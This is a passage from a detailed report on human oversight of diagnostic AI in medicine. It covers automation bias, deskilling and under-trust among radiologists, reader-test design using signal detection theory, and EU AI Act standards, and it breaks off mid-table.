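Some of this over-reliance has little to do with AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was presented as coming from AI or from a human expert. Replacing the software with a colleague's second opinion would therefore not eliminate the problem.

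Reviewers who accept a device's wrong outputs make the same errors as the device, but some matching errors are coincidental, because a difficult case can lead both to the same error independently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts every answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, so its count includes residents who would have made the same mistake without the AI.

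Doctors can often reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without seeing its suggestion. In an experiment in Spain, reported in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients. The AI produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them only in consultations chosen at random. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. So at most 17 percentage points of the 55.8% were due to the AI, and that difference was not statistically significant.

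### Searching less after a "normal" result

The closest evidence to a chest X-ray marked normal comes from a test of breast-screening readers at the University of Nottingham. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) reports that ten readers interpreted mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas. The final 60 cases included 14 cancers that the AI had failed to mark and 14 false alarms. The errors were the product's own, but the researchers had chosen a set with unusually many of them.

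For the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the AI. The 39% is a *detection rate*, the share of the device's wrong outputs that the reviewer catches.

False alarms did no such harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases with false alarms when they used AI, and 21% when they read alone. On one healthy woman's mammogram, the AI made two marks, which it scored 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wanted to recall her when they read alone, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them, as a missing mark does.

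Eye-tracking cameras also found that readers looked slightly less often at cancers the AI had missed, fixing their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without. Fixations were also shorter, though AuntMinnie reports this for the missed cancers and the team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), reports it for the false alarms. A 6% drop in fixations seems too small to explain why sensitivity fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

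Looking at less of an image can be sensible. In a Dutch-led study, 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of which showed cancer. *Sharper Screening* reports that their eyes covered less of the breast when they had AI. But RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports that they spent more time on areas with real lesions and distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately. The average reading time was about 30 seconds with or without AI.

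Reduced searching would therefore be hard to detect from reading times. It would show up as missed findings clustered in images the device had not flagged, or outside the area it had marked. These missed lesions may also be the faintest, so a hospital would need to know how often its readers find similar ones without AI.

### Losing skill through long use

A reviewer who relies on a device for months may become worse at the task itself. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, published in a Lancet journal. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI can mark possible polyps on the screen as the doctor searches. The study included only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after four centres began using it routinely.

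According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such procedures before the change and 22.4% of 648 after it. The six-point fall persisted after statistical adjustment. However, the study was not randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) recorded how often each of 13 doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm. The trial covered 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn.

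| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

This weakens the case for skill loss without disproving it. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28% to about 23% is still within the margin of error. The Norwegian trial also did not count polyps under 5 mm. In an earlier randomised trial, AI mainly helped doctors find small adenomas, so doctors who have come to rely on it may start missing small ones first. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) conclude from a study of only six doctors that trainees who learn with AI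 go on to perform better colonoscopies.

A doctor's loss of skill would show when the device is off, such as during a computer failure. While it is on, the AI's marks can make up for the decline, and the hospital's results may look excellent. The decline would still matter for oversight, because finding what the software has missed takes the same skill as working without it.

### Ignoring correct output

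Clinicians can also trust a device too little. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of 54,991 women. If any of the three flagged a woman, radiologists decided together whether to recall her for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports the outcomes by who flagged the woman.

| Flagged by | Women recalled | Recalled women who had cancer |
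|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| The AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| The AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| The AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The radiologists were about three times as likely to recall a woman flagged by one colleague as a woman flagged only by the AI. Among the women they recalled, however, those flagged by the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. The radiologists may have trusted the AI too little, but they presumably recalled the most suspicious of its cases, so the 22% cancer rate among those women doesn't apply to the women they sent home. The researchers note that the AI may respond to signs that a radiologist can hardly see. Only follow-up of the women sent home can show how many cancers the discussions missed.

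*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports that the second reader missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings. The AI had correctly flagged 13 of these, but the second reader dismissed the flags. The first reader had also missed the other 32.

Physicians may also reject correct suggestions from language models. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians six difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and the others 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who had followed its suggestions more closely would have done better. Some may have rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though the trial did not test this, and others may have asked the model poor questions.

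Frequent false alarms can lead people to ignore a device. In a study of a sepsis warning system installed in hundreds of American hospitals, about 88% of alerts were false. Nurses and doctors who get used to dismissing false alerts will dismiss some correct ones too.

A hospital reviewer who rejects correct outputs may dismiss a cancer that the device flagged and a later test confirms. A high override rate (the share of all outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects) can therefore be a bad sign. Anyone who cites it as proof of careful review would also need the false-override rate, the share of *correct* outputs that the reviewer rejects.

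### Remedies that researchers have tested

**Training.** The Pakistani physicians were misled despite their 20-hour course. Because all of them had taken it, the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* (Preston, Habli and colleagues, 2026), which discusses software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note, cites research across industries suggesting that neither training nor holding people accountable is a viable way to address over-reliance. A doctor checking such a draft hours later has to rely on their memory of what the patient said, which a course cannot restore, and can easily overlook an omission in a fluent text.

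General warnings seem to do little to stop clinicians from following wrong AI advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians followed such advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A sentence in the manual may therefore not be enough to meet Article 14's awareness duty.

A warning about the particular case worked better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put errors into the advice for three of them. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

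The rating was the average of scores from three other language models, so a second layer of AI guided where the physicians looked. Other models may easily spot an error that a researcher has planted but be worse at spotting a natural one if they tend to make the same mistake. A green light on a wrong answer could make a physician less careful than no light at all.

**Explanations.** In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short text and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

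| Format of the advice | How often the AI was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Radiologists who followed the AI when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 65% for the top one | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

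Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for that. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as without it, although each figure rests on only a handful of cases. More of the gain may have come from the model being right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step, and from radiologists accepting correct advice more readily when it was well explained. A hospital that bought this feature to strengthen oversight might therefore get better diagnoses but no better detection of errors.

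Radiologists followed wrong answers far more often when the AI listed five diagnoses with a wrong one at the top than when it used either of the other formats. This matters to designers because such a list resembles the way doctors normally work, and showing alternatives might be expected to encourage doubt.

Experts on automation bias often recommend that clinicians form an opinion before seeing the AI's, because a clinician who has already committed to an answer should be less influenced by the machine's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested the order in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), with 70 American physicians and a customised version of GPT-4. Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% if they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and then revised, and 85% if they saw the analysis first. The three-point difference was not significant,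 but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 points.

These results don't settle whether answering first helps people catch errors, because the researchers did not plant any. The AI was usually right, which favours whoever relies on it more. Still, when physicians answered first and then consulted the AI, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases.

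Having the physician go first protected the physician from the AI's influence, but the trial also showed that it let the physician's answer influence the AI. Although the AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, it had access to that answer. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software that only analyses an X-ray doesn't have this problem, because it isn't given the radiologist's reading.

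### Screening programmes where readers did better with AI

The strongest evidence for AI-assisted reading comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could also use the AI's findings as they read.

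| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that emerged between screening rounds, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. The second row, which comes from the completed trial, is the most important for safety. Cancers that emerge between screening rounds, called *interval cancers*, include those that the readers missed, so we would expect more of them if AI had made the radiologists much less careful overall. The trial showed that the rate with AI was not meaningfully worse, but it did not show that the rate was better. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

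Results from routine screening are consistent with this. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarises PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women, in which screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, while recalls stayed about the same. In Denmark's programme, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women after AI was introduced, and false alarms fell by about a third. At a Scottish screening centre, the usual process found cancer in 106 of 10,889 women, and AI helped to find another 11, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

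The breast screening programmes found more cancers with AI, despite any mistakes readers accepted from it. This is evidence against the claim that automation bias makes AI dangerous in breast screening.

### What a good average can hide

A programme can find more cancers even though its readers have become much worse at catching the AI's errors. Suppose that, of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI flags 800 and misses 200. In this table, the percentages for the cancers the AI misses come from the Nottingham experiment, and the others are invented.

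| | Readers alone | Readers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 800 cancers that the AI flags | 600 found (75%) | 720 found (90%) |
| 200 cancers that the AI misses | 142 found (71%) | 78 found (39%) |
| All 1,000 | 742 found (74.2%) | 798 found (79.8%) |

The totals are close to the sensitivities in MASAI. The programme finds 56 more cancers overall, but 64 women whose cancers readers alone would have found now get a normal result. MASAI doesn't show that this happened, because its results would look similar if readers had caught the AI's misses as often as they would without it and gained a little less from its correct flags.

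When the AI is good, the share of all cancers found depends little on how many of the AI's misses readers catch. If *s* is the share of cancers that the AI flags, *a* the share of those that readers accept, and *d* the share of the AI's misses that readers detect, then readers with AI find *sa* + (1 − *s*)*d* of all cancers. With the table's figures, that is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 79.8%. Readers who caught none of the AI's misses would still find 72%, about two percentage points less than readers working alone.

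MASAI also tested a whole workflow, which combined sorting with decision support (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). Its results therefore cannot isolate how well a radiologist reviews the AI's output.

Better software does not necessarily help with the cancers that people miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The figure for interval cancers stayed at about 45%. A reader who relied on the score would therefore get the least help with the cancers hardest for people to see.

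### Why clinics may differ from the laboratory

Laboratory figures probably overstate the harm in a clinic, mainly because experiments include so many AI errors. Dratsch and colleagues made 30% of their test suggestions wrong, while the chest X-ray software that Storey and colleagues studied missed something significant in about one in 400 of the films it marked normal. Participants in an experiment also know that no patient will suffer, and they often have no earlier images or colleagues to consult.

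*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real consultations, in which some doctors received a language model's assessment before seeing the patient. Their notes were statistically indistinguishable from those of doctors without the chatbot, which suggests that they were not copying its conclusions. But the result would have been the same if they had ignored the chatbot altogether, and the trial did not examine what happened when the chatbot was wrong.

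A low error rate reduces the number of mistakes that reach the reviewer, but it doesn't necessarily help the reviewer catch a larger share of them. The visual-search researcher Jeremy Wolfe points out in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare. Laboratory studies might therefore understate the risk that a reviewer misses any given error.

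The chest X-ray trial allows a rough estimate of how many findings reviewers might miss. Its radiologists, working without the software's influence, caught the 31 significant findings that the software missed. If seeing the word "normal" had reduced their detection by the same proportion as in Nottingham, they would have missed about 14 of the 31. That is about one miss for every 900 films marked normal, and most radiologists would never learn that they had missed one. The true number could be much lower or higher, because the Nottingham figure comes from mammography and from only ten readers.

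## Designing and testing oversight before the device is sold

Before sale, a manufacturer can test whether radiologists notice its software's mistakes. It shows them films the software misread, with the wrong mark left on the screen, and counts how many errors they catch. Article 14 of the AI Act does not clearly require such a test, and there is no finished European standard for running one. The test comes after the screen, workflow and instructions have been designed, so correcting them after a poor result is expensive.

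### Errors and the time to catch them

The manufacturer starts by listing the errors that a person has to catch. An entry such as "incorrect output" in the risk file is too vague, because different people can see different errors. For the chest X-ray software, the list might begin like this:

| Error | Who could notice it | What they would need | Time before it affects a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
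| The software marks a film with a faint nodule as normal | Radiologist | The full film and earlier films | Minutes, if the treating doctor acts on the mark |
| It scores a blurred film | Radiographer | A warning that the score may be unreliable | Minutes, while the patient is still in the room |
| It scores a child's film, though the manufacturer tested it only on adults | Radiographer or treating doctor | The patient's age beside the mark | Minutes |
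| It misses more disease after the hospital changes its scanner | Someone who compares results over several weeks | The weekly share of "normal" marks and a re-read sample | Each day adds more patients |

Whoever checks for errors has to catch them before they do harm, and needs enough time to look. A radiologist with 120 films in a four-hour session has two minutes for each. If reading a film takes 80 seconds and comparing it with last year's takes another 60, there isn't time for the comparison, and the manufacturer should not count it as a safeguard. The manufacturer's estimate of the time available should also allow for how the hospital will use the software. If the hospital expects faster reading and raises the list to 160 films, the radiologist has 90 seconds for each.

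When nobody could act in time, the manufacturer has to reduce the risk in the design itself, for example by lowering the threshold so that the software marks fewer films as normal.

### Choosing the review and building the controls

The form of review depends largely on the list of errors. If a radiologist reads every film before the treating doctor acts, the faint nodule has a good chance of being found, but the reading takes up most of the time the software was supposed to save. Review on alert takes less time because the radiologist reads only the films that the software flags as uncertain. However, a nodule that the software marks as normal with high confidence triggers no alert. Re-reading a sample of films afterwards can reveal the problem with the new scanner, but by then the patient with the nodule has gone home. Most products will therefore need more than one form of review.

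Article 14 refers to disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, which could be separate functions in the X-ray software's controls. A radiologist disregards the mark by reporting the film as if the mark were not there, and overrides it by replacing "normal" with "nodule" in the record. Reversing it also means undoing anything it has already triggered, such as a low place in the queue or a message to the treating doctor.

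If accepting a mark takes one click and rejecting it opens a form with six fields, users have an incentive to accept marks, especially late in a session. The manufacturer can time both actions and shorten the slower one.

When a hospital uses the stop function to switch the software off, films that the software had moved to the bottom of the worklist should return to their ordinary place. Otherwise, the software's last decisions will still determine which patients wait.

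### The draft European standard and the international guidance

The European draft standard is prEN 18229-3, "AI trustworthiness framework – Part 3: Human oversight". BSI released the British edition, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment on 30 July 2026, and DIN released the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, with comments open until 7 October. According to BSI, the draft contains both requirements and guidance. It mainly addresses organisations that put AI systems on the market and is not specific to any sector, so a manufacturer of X-ray software would have to work out the clinical details.

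The contents list that DIN publishes has headings for risk scenarios, the "reaction timeframe", and overload and conflict. It includes three categories of oversight measure: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Clause 5.5.2 is titled "Testing for automation bias".

It is not publicly clear whether clause 5.5.2 sets a pass mark. Its title does not show this, or whether the clause requires a test with real users. The clause begins on page 21 and the next one starts on the same page, so it is short, but a pass mark would fit in one line. There is no pass mark in BSI's statement of the draft's scope, or in the description that VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, gave in February 2026 of what the oversight standard was to cover. A manufacturer can check by buying the draft from DIN for €105.20 or more, but the wording may still change.

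As of early December 2026, prEN 18229-3 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *European standards supporting the AI Act* illustrates the steps that normally follow with the draft on quality management. The committee reviewed the comments on that draft, and the national standards bodies then received the text for a formal vote. If prEN 18229-3 is adopted, the Commission must still cite it in the Official Journal before compliance with it gives a presumption of meeting Article 14.

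Older documents use a different number for this work. A guide to human oversight from AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, mentions a single draft, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. In CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), part 1 covers only logging. The AESIA guide offers practical recommendations to use until the harmonised standards are ready.

These standards may end up determining what "effective" oversight means in practice, so it matters who can follow their drafting. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026, dated 27 November), European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho calls for more openness in that process.

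ISO/IEC 42105 is an international guidance document on the same subject, and its use is voluntary. The 2025 text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology*, was a draft international standard, with a German comment period that ended on 16 February 2026. Even a final version would not give a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because only a European standard cited in the Official Journal can do that. A manufacturer could still cite it as evidence of accepted practice.

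### Checklists or tests with people

An assessor can check oversight by asking for documents or by watching people work, whatever the final standard contains. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) set out the case for and against each method in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*

A checklist turns Article 14 into items such as whether the overseer has had suitable training, knows about the tendency to trust the system too much, and has a stop button. An auditor can work through it quickly, and two auditors should reach similar answers. But a product can satisfy every item while its users miss most of its errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum add that such a list can never be complete, because someone could always specify more skills or working conditions, such as a limit on how long a person may spend on oversight.

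In an empirical test, people oversee the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This produces direct evidence, but the manufacturer needs specialists in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one setting may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, for instance whether to do so after every software update or change of staff.

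Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest combining checklists and tests, with a test where the checklist gives no clear result. That seems too lenient for medical devices. X-ray software with a warning about automation bias, a training course and a large override button would get a clear result, so nobody would test whether radiologists catch its errors. It would be better to base the decision on possible harm and require a test for any error that could delay a cancer diagnosis, even when the paperwork looks good.

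Their worry about cost also weighs less here than in other fields, because manufacturers of medical devices already run studies with users.

Recent checklists contain more probing questions. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) asks developers of hiring software which design choices reduce automation bias, whether more than one person oversees each case, and whether the system shows alternatives instead of a single prediction. Answering such questions seriously would probably improve the product, but a developer could answer these three without having watched a recruiter use the software.

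A broader scheme has the same gap. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into specific checks and label each one a control or a test. Controls concern processes, documents and safeguards. Tests are empirical evaluations under specified conditions. For human agency and oversight they list seven methods, all of them controls:

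- manual override
- supervisory control
- governance of oversight within the organisation
- informed consent
- user preferences
- the choice to opt in or out
- audit trails

The scheme's supervisory control requirement is the most relevant to human oversight, because the assessor must judge whether operators can supervise the system and intervene. The audit trail requirement is also useful because it calls for logs that reveal tampering. The scheme includes actual tests of technical robustness, such as stress testing and simulated attacks, but it doesn't require evidence of how often a radiologist notices the software's mistakes.

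Buscemi and colleagues do not present their list as exhaustive. A reader test would fit their framework well, because it evaluates the final product empirically and they count interaction with users as part of that product.

### A reader test with invented numbers

Suppose the manufacturer recruits 16 radiologists from hospitals like those that will buy the software. Each reads the same 200 films twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the software's marks and once without. Eight start with the software and eight without, so that familiarity with the films favours neither condition.

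| Films | Number | Software's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 40 | Normal (wrong) |
| Abnormal | 40 | Abnormal (right) |
| Normal | 100 | Normal (right) |
| Normal | 20 | Abnormal (wrong) |

The first row is the hardest to fill. At the five hospital sites Storey and colleagues studied, collecting 40 significant misses would have taken more than a year. The manufacturer could instead take films the software had correctly flagged and change the mark to "normal". But those lesions would probably be easier to see, which would make the radiologists look more vigilant than they are.

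The 16 radiologists produce 640 readings of the 40 wrongly marked films in each condition. Without the software they find the abnormality in 512 readings, or 80%. With the wrong "normal" mark on the screen they find it in 384, or 60%, so the mark lowers detection by 20 percentage points.

Radiologists missed 20% of these lesions when they read without the software, so the product accounts only for misses above that rate.

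If all the readings were independent, the margin of error on the 20-point loss would be about 5 points either way, but it is wider because the same radiologists read the same films. For a single radiologist with 40 such films, the margin on the 60% alone is about 15 points. The test can therefore help evaluate the design, but it is not much use for evaluating an individual radiologist.

Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, a company can claim afterwards that almost any oversight arrangement was the best possible one. A manufacturer can guard against this by writing down, before the first reading, which findings count and how large a loss would make it change the design.

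### Whether readers see less or demand more evidence

The 20-point loss may have occurred because radiologists became worse at telling diseased films from healthy ones with the software on, or because they could tell them apart as well as before but wanted stronger evidence before contradicting the software. These explanations call for different remedies, and we cannot tell from the detection rate which is right.

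*Signal detection theory*, a framework from psychology and statistics for decisions based on uncertain evidence, can separate them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose it for oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They distinguish a person's *sensitivity*, how well the person detects errors, from *response bias*, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of apparent evidence. Sensitivity here differs from the usual medical term, which means the share of diseased patients that a test or reader finds.

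The theory assumes that each film gives the radiologist an impression of how suspicious it looks. Films that the software has wrongly marked as normal look more suspicious on average than healthy ones, but the two groups overlap. The radiologist rejects the mark when the impression passes some threshold. If the impressions in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the distance between the centres of the curves is

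d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-override rate).

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. Half of the curve lies below the centre, so z(0.50) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(0.84) is about 1. Shares under one half give negative values. For a radiologist who rejects 75% of the wrong marks and 5% of the correct ones, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.32. Someone who rejects marks without regard to the film has a d′ of zero.

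| Radiologist | Wrong marks caught | Correct marks rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 5% | 2.32 |
| B | 90% | 15% | 2.32 |
| C | 75% | 20% | 1.52 |

Detection rates alone don't show how well A, B and C distinguish good marks from bad ones. B catches the most errors because it rejects marks on weaker evidence, but it distinguishes good marks from bad ones no better than A. C catches as many errors as A but raises four times as many false alarms.

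In the reader test, the false alarms come from the 100 healthy films that the software correctly marked as normal. Suppose that radiologists working alone call 10% of them abnormal. The same 20-point loss could then belong to either of two results:

| | Abnormal films found | Healthy films called abnormal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 80% | 10% | 2.12 |
| With the software, higher threshold | 60% | 3% | 2.13 |
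| With the software, poorer discrimination | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |

If d′ has stayed the same, the radiologists still see what they saw before but defer to the software more. The manufacturer might replace the word "normal" with "no finding above threshold", or tell readers which lesions the software tends to miss. If d′ has fallen, urging readers to be more suspicious would produce more false alarms as well as more detections. They may be searching the film less thoroughly, in which case hiding the software's mark until they have recorded their own reading could help. The manufacturer would have to test either change, since a plausible remedy may have no effect.

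Some deference to the classifier is reasonable. According to the theory in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person helped by a classifier does best with two thresholds for reporting a finding, and should require stronger evidence when the classifier has found nothing. Lost performance is therefore not always a sign of carelessness, although a missed tumour harms the patient either way.

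*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) suggests that software can change how much evidence people require for a decision without changing their overall accuracy. In the experiment, 290 lay participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity (d′), but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to accept that the theme was present. Those who only explored the evidence needed about as much as people working alone, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

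Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task improved discrimination but did not change the threshold. That conclusion goes too far for medicine, since their "experts" were members of the public who knew more about word puzzles. The experiment is still a good reason to report false overrides as well as detection in any reader test.

A d′ value would make a poor pass mark by itself, because two radiologists with the same d′ can strike different balances between missed disease and false alarms. Suppose 40,000 films are marked normal, 100 of them wrongly, which is about the rate that Storey and colleagues found. Radiologist A would catch 75 of the errors and wrongly reject 1,995 correct marks. Radiologist B, with the same d′, would catch 90 and wrongly reject 5,985. B finds 15 more patients with significant disease but raises 3,990 more false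 alarms, many of which would lead to a needless CT scan. Which radiologist is preferable depends on the harm from a missed lesion and the capacity for extra scans.

It can still show whether a target is achievable. A rule that radiologists must catch 90% of wrong marks and reject at most 5% of correct ones requires a d′ of about 2.93. To meet it, A and B would need better images, more time or more information about the patient, because becoming more or less suspicious would not be enough.

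The calculation fails when a reader catches everything or never raises a false alarm, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. Analysts usually adjust the count by half a case to avoid this, so that 40 out of 40 becomes 39.5. The calculation also assumes equally wide bell curves, which may be wrong because diseased lungs, with anything from faint nodules to large tumours, vary more in appearance than healthy ones. A manufacturer should therefore publish both rates and not only the d′ derived from them.

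### Fitting the test into usability engineering

Manufacturers can do all this within an existing process. IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices, describes how to analyse, specify, develop and evaluate a device's usability where it affects safety. The manufacturer can list "radiologist accepts a wrong 'normal' mark" in the analysis as a use error that could cause serious harm. It can try early versions of the screen with a few radiologists and run the reader test on the finished product as part of the final evaluation.

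Measuring detection rates requires many films per person, as in the invented test, so the usual kind of usability test would be too small. With 15 participants, the minimum per user group that the FDA recommends, a manufacturer can discover that people overlook the reject button. But even if all 15 find it on a single try, as many as 18% of users could still miss it.

The session should also record where the failure occurs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) separates monitoring, in which a person looks for signs of a problem, from intervention, in which the person acts on it. In the invented test, radiologists missed the abnormality in 256 of the 640 readings with the software on, or 40%. Suppose that in 16 of these they noticed the lesion but failed to reject the mark. A better button could then reduce the miss rate to 37.5% at most. The remaining misses would depend on what the radiologists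 see and how they judge it.

IEC 62366-1 may not fully cover careless approval. The standard applies to normal use, which includes both correct use and use errors. Manufacturers can use its process to identify the risks of *abnormal use*, but not to assess or reduce them. A radiologist who looks at the film and is misled by the mark has made a use error, but knowingly signing a whole list without opening the films might count as abnormal use. A manufacturer could then leave the problem unaddressed. That would be harder to justify under the AI Act, because Article 14 also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

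### From the test room to a busy clinic

A good result before sale may not last, even if the radiologists lose none of their skill. In the invented test, 40 of the 140 "normal" marks are wrong, or about two in seven. In the clinic the figure may be one in 400. After months in which nearly every doubt about a mark turns out to be unfounded, a radiologist may well raise the threshold. With d′ fixed at 2.32, the effect on detection is large:

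| Correct marks rejected | Wrong marks caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 75% |
| 2% | 60% |
| 1% | 50% |

The hospital would probably welcome the fall in false alarms and never notice the missed lesions that came with it. A short test is unlikely to reveal such a drift. In Benk and Miller's experiment, the thresholds of people who received recommendations, with or without an explanation, had already shifted between the first ten puzzles and the last ten, but 35 minutes of word puzzles can't show what would happen over a year of radiology.

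A fully realistic test is hardly possible. If one in 400 of the films that the software marked normal were wrongly marked, each radiologist would have to read 16,000 of them to see 40 errors, which would take more than 530 hours at two minutes a film. At one in 20, each would have to read only 800 films, which would take about 27 hours. That study would still be demanding, but errors would be far rarer than in the 200-film version, and the manufacturer could spread the reading over sessions as long as a real shift, interrupted by phone calls and urgent cases.

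The people in a study may also differ from those who use the device in practice. Radiologists in a study know they will be scored, as cytologists do when they take their yearly test. A test on radiologists provides no evidence about the treating doctor in a clinic like the one in Singapore, so that doctor needs a separate test.

Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open when the study should be repeated, which matters once the software is updated. Repeating the whole study after a security patch would be wasteful. A new threshold, a redesigned screen or a retrained model is a stronger reason to repeat it, because each can change which errors reach the reviewer or how the reviewer responds to them.

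The manufacturer can at least state the conditions under which its radiologists passed the test: two minutes per film, earlier images on screen, and no more than four hours at a stretch. If the instructions for use list these as oversight measures, a hospital that allows 45 seconds per film would fail to meet its duty under Article 26. An inspector could establish this by comparing the number of films on the worklist with the hours on the rota.

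## Measuring reviewer engagement in the hospital

A hospital can distinguish careful reviewers of AI output from careless ones mostly by testing them with cases whose answers it already knows. Signatures, viewing times and override rates are easier to collect, but they can look the same for both kinds of reviewer. Before measuring anyone, the hospital has to give its reviewers a fair chance of catching errors, because otherwise a poor result may reflect the rota rather than how carefully the radiologist works.

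### Naming people and giving them authority

Article 26 requires suitable overseers but doesn't specify how to organise them. An appendix to *Keeping an Eye on AI* works through the example of software that checks head CT scans for bleeding and strokes. The appendix divides oversight into three layers.

| Layer | Who | When they check | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
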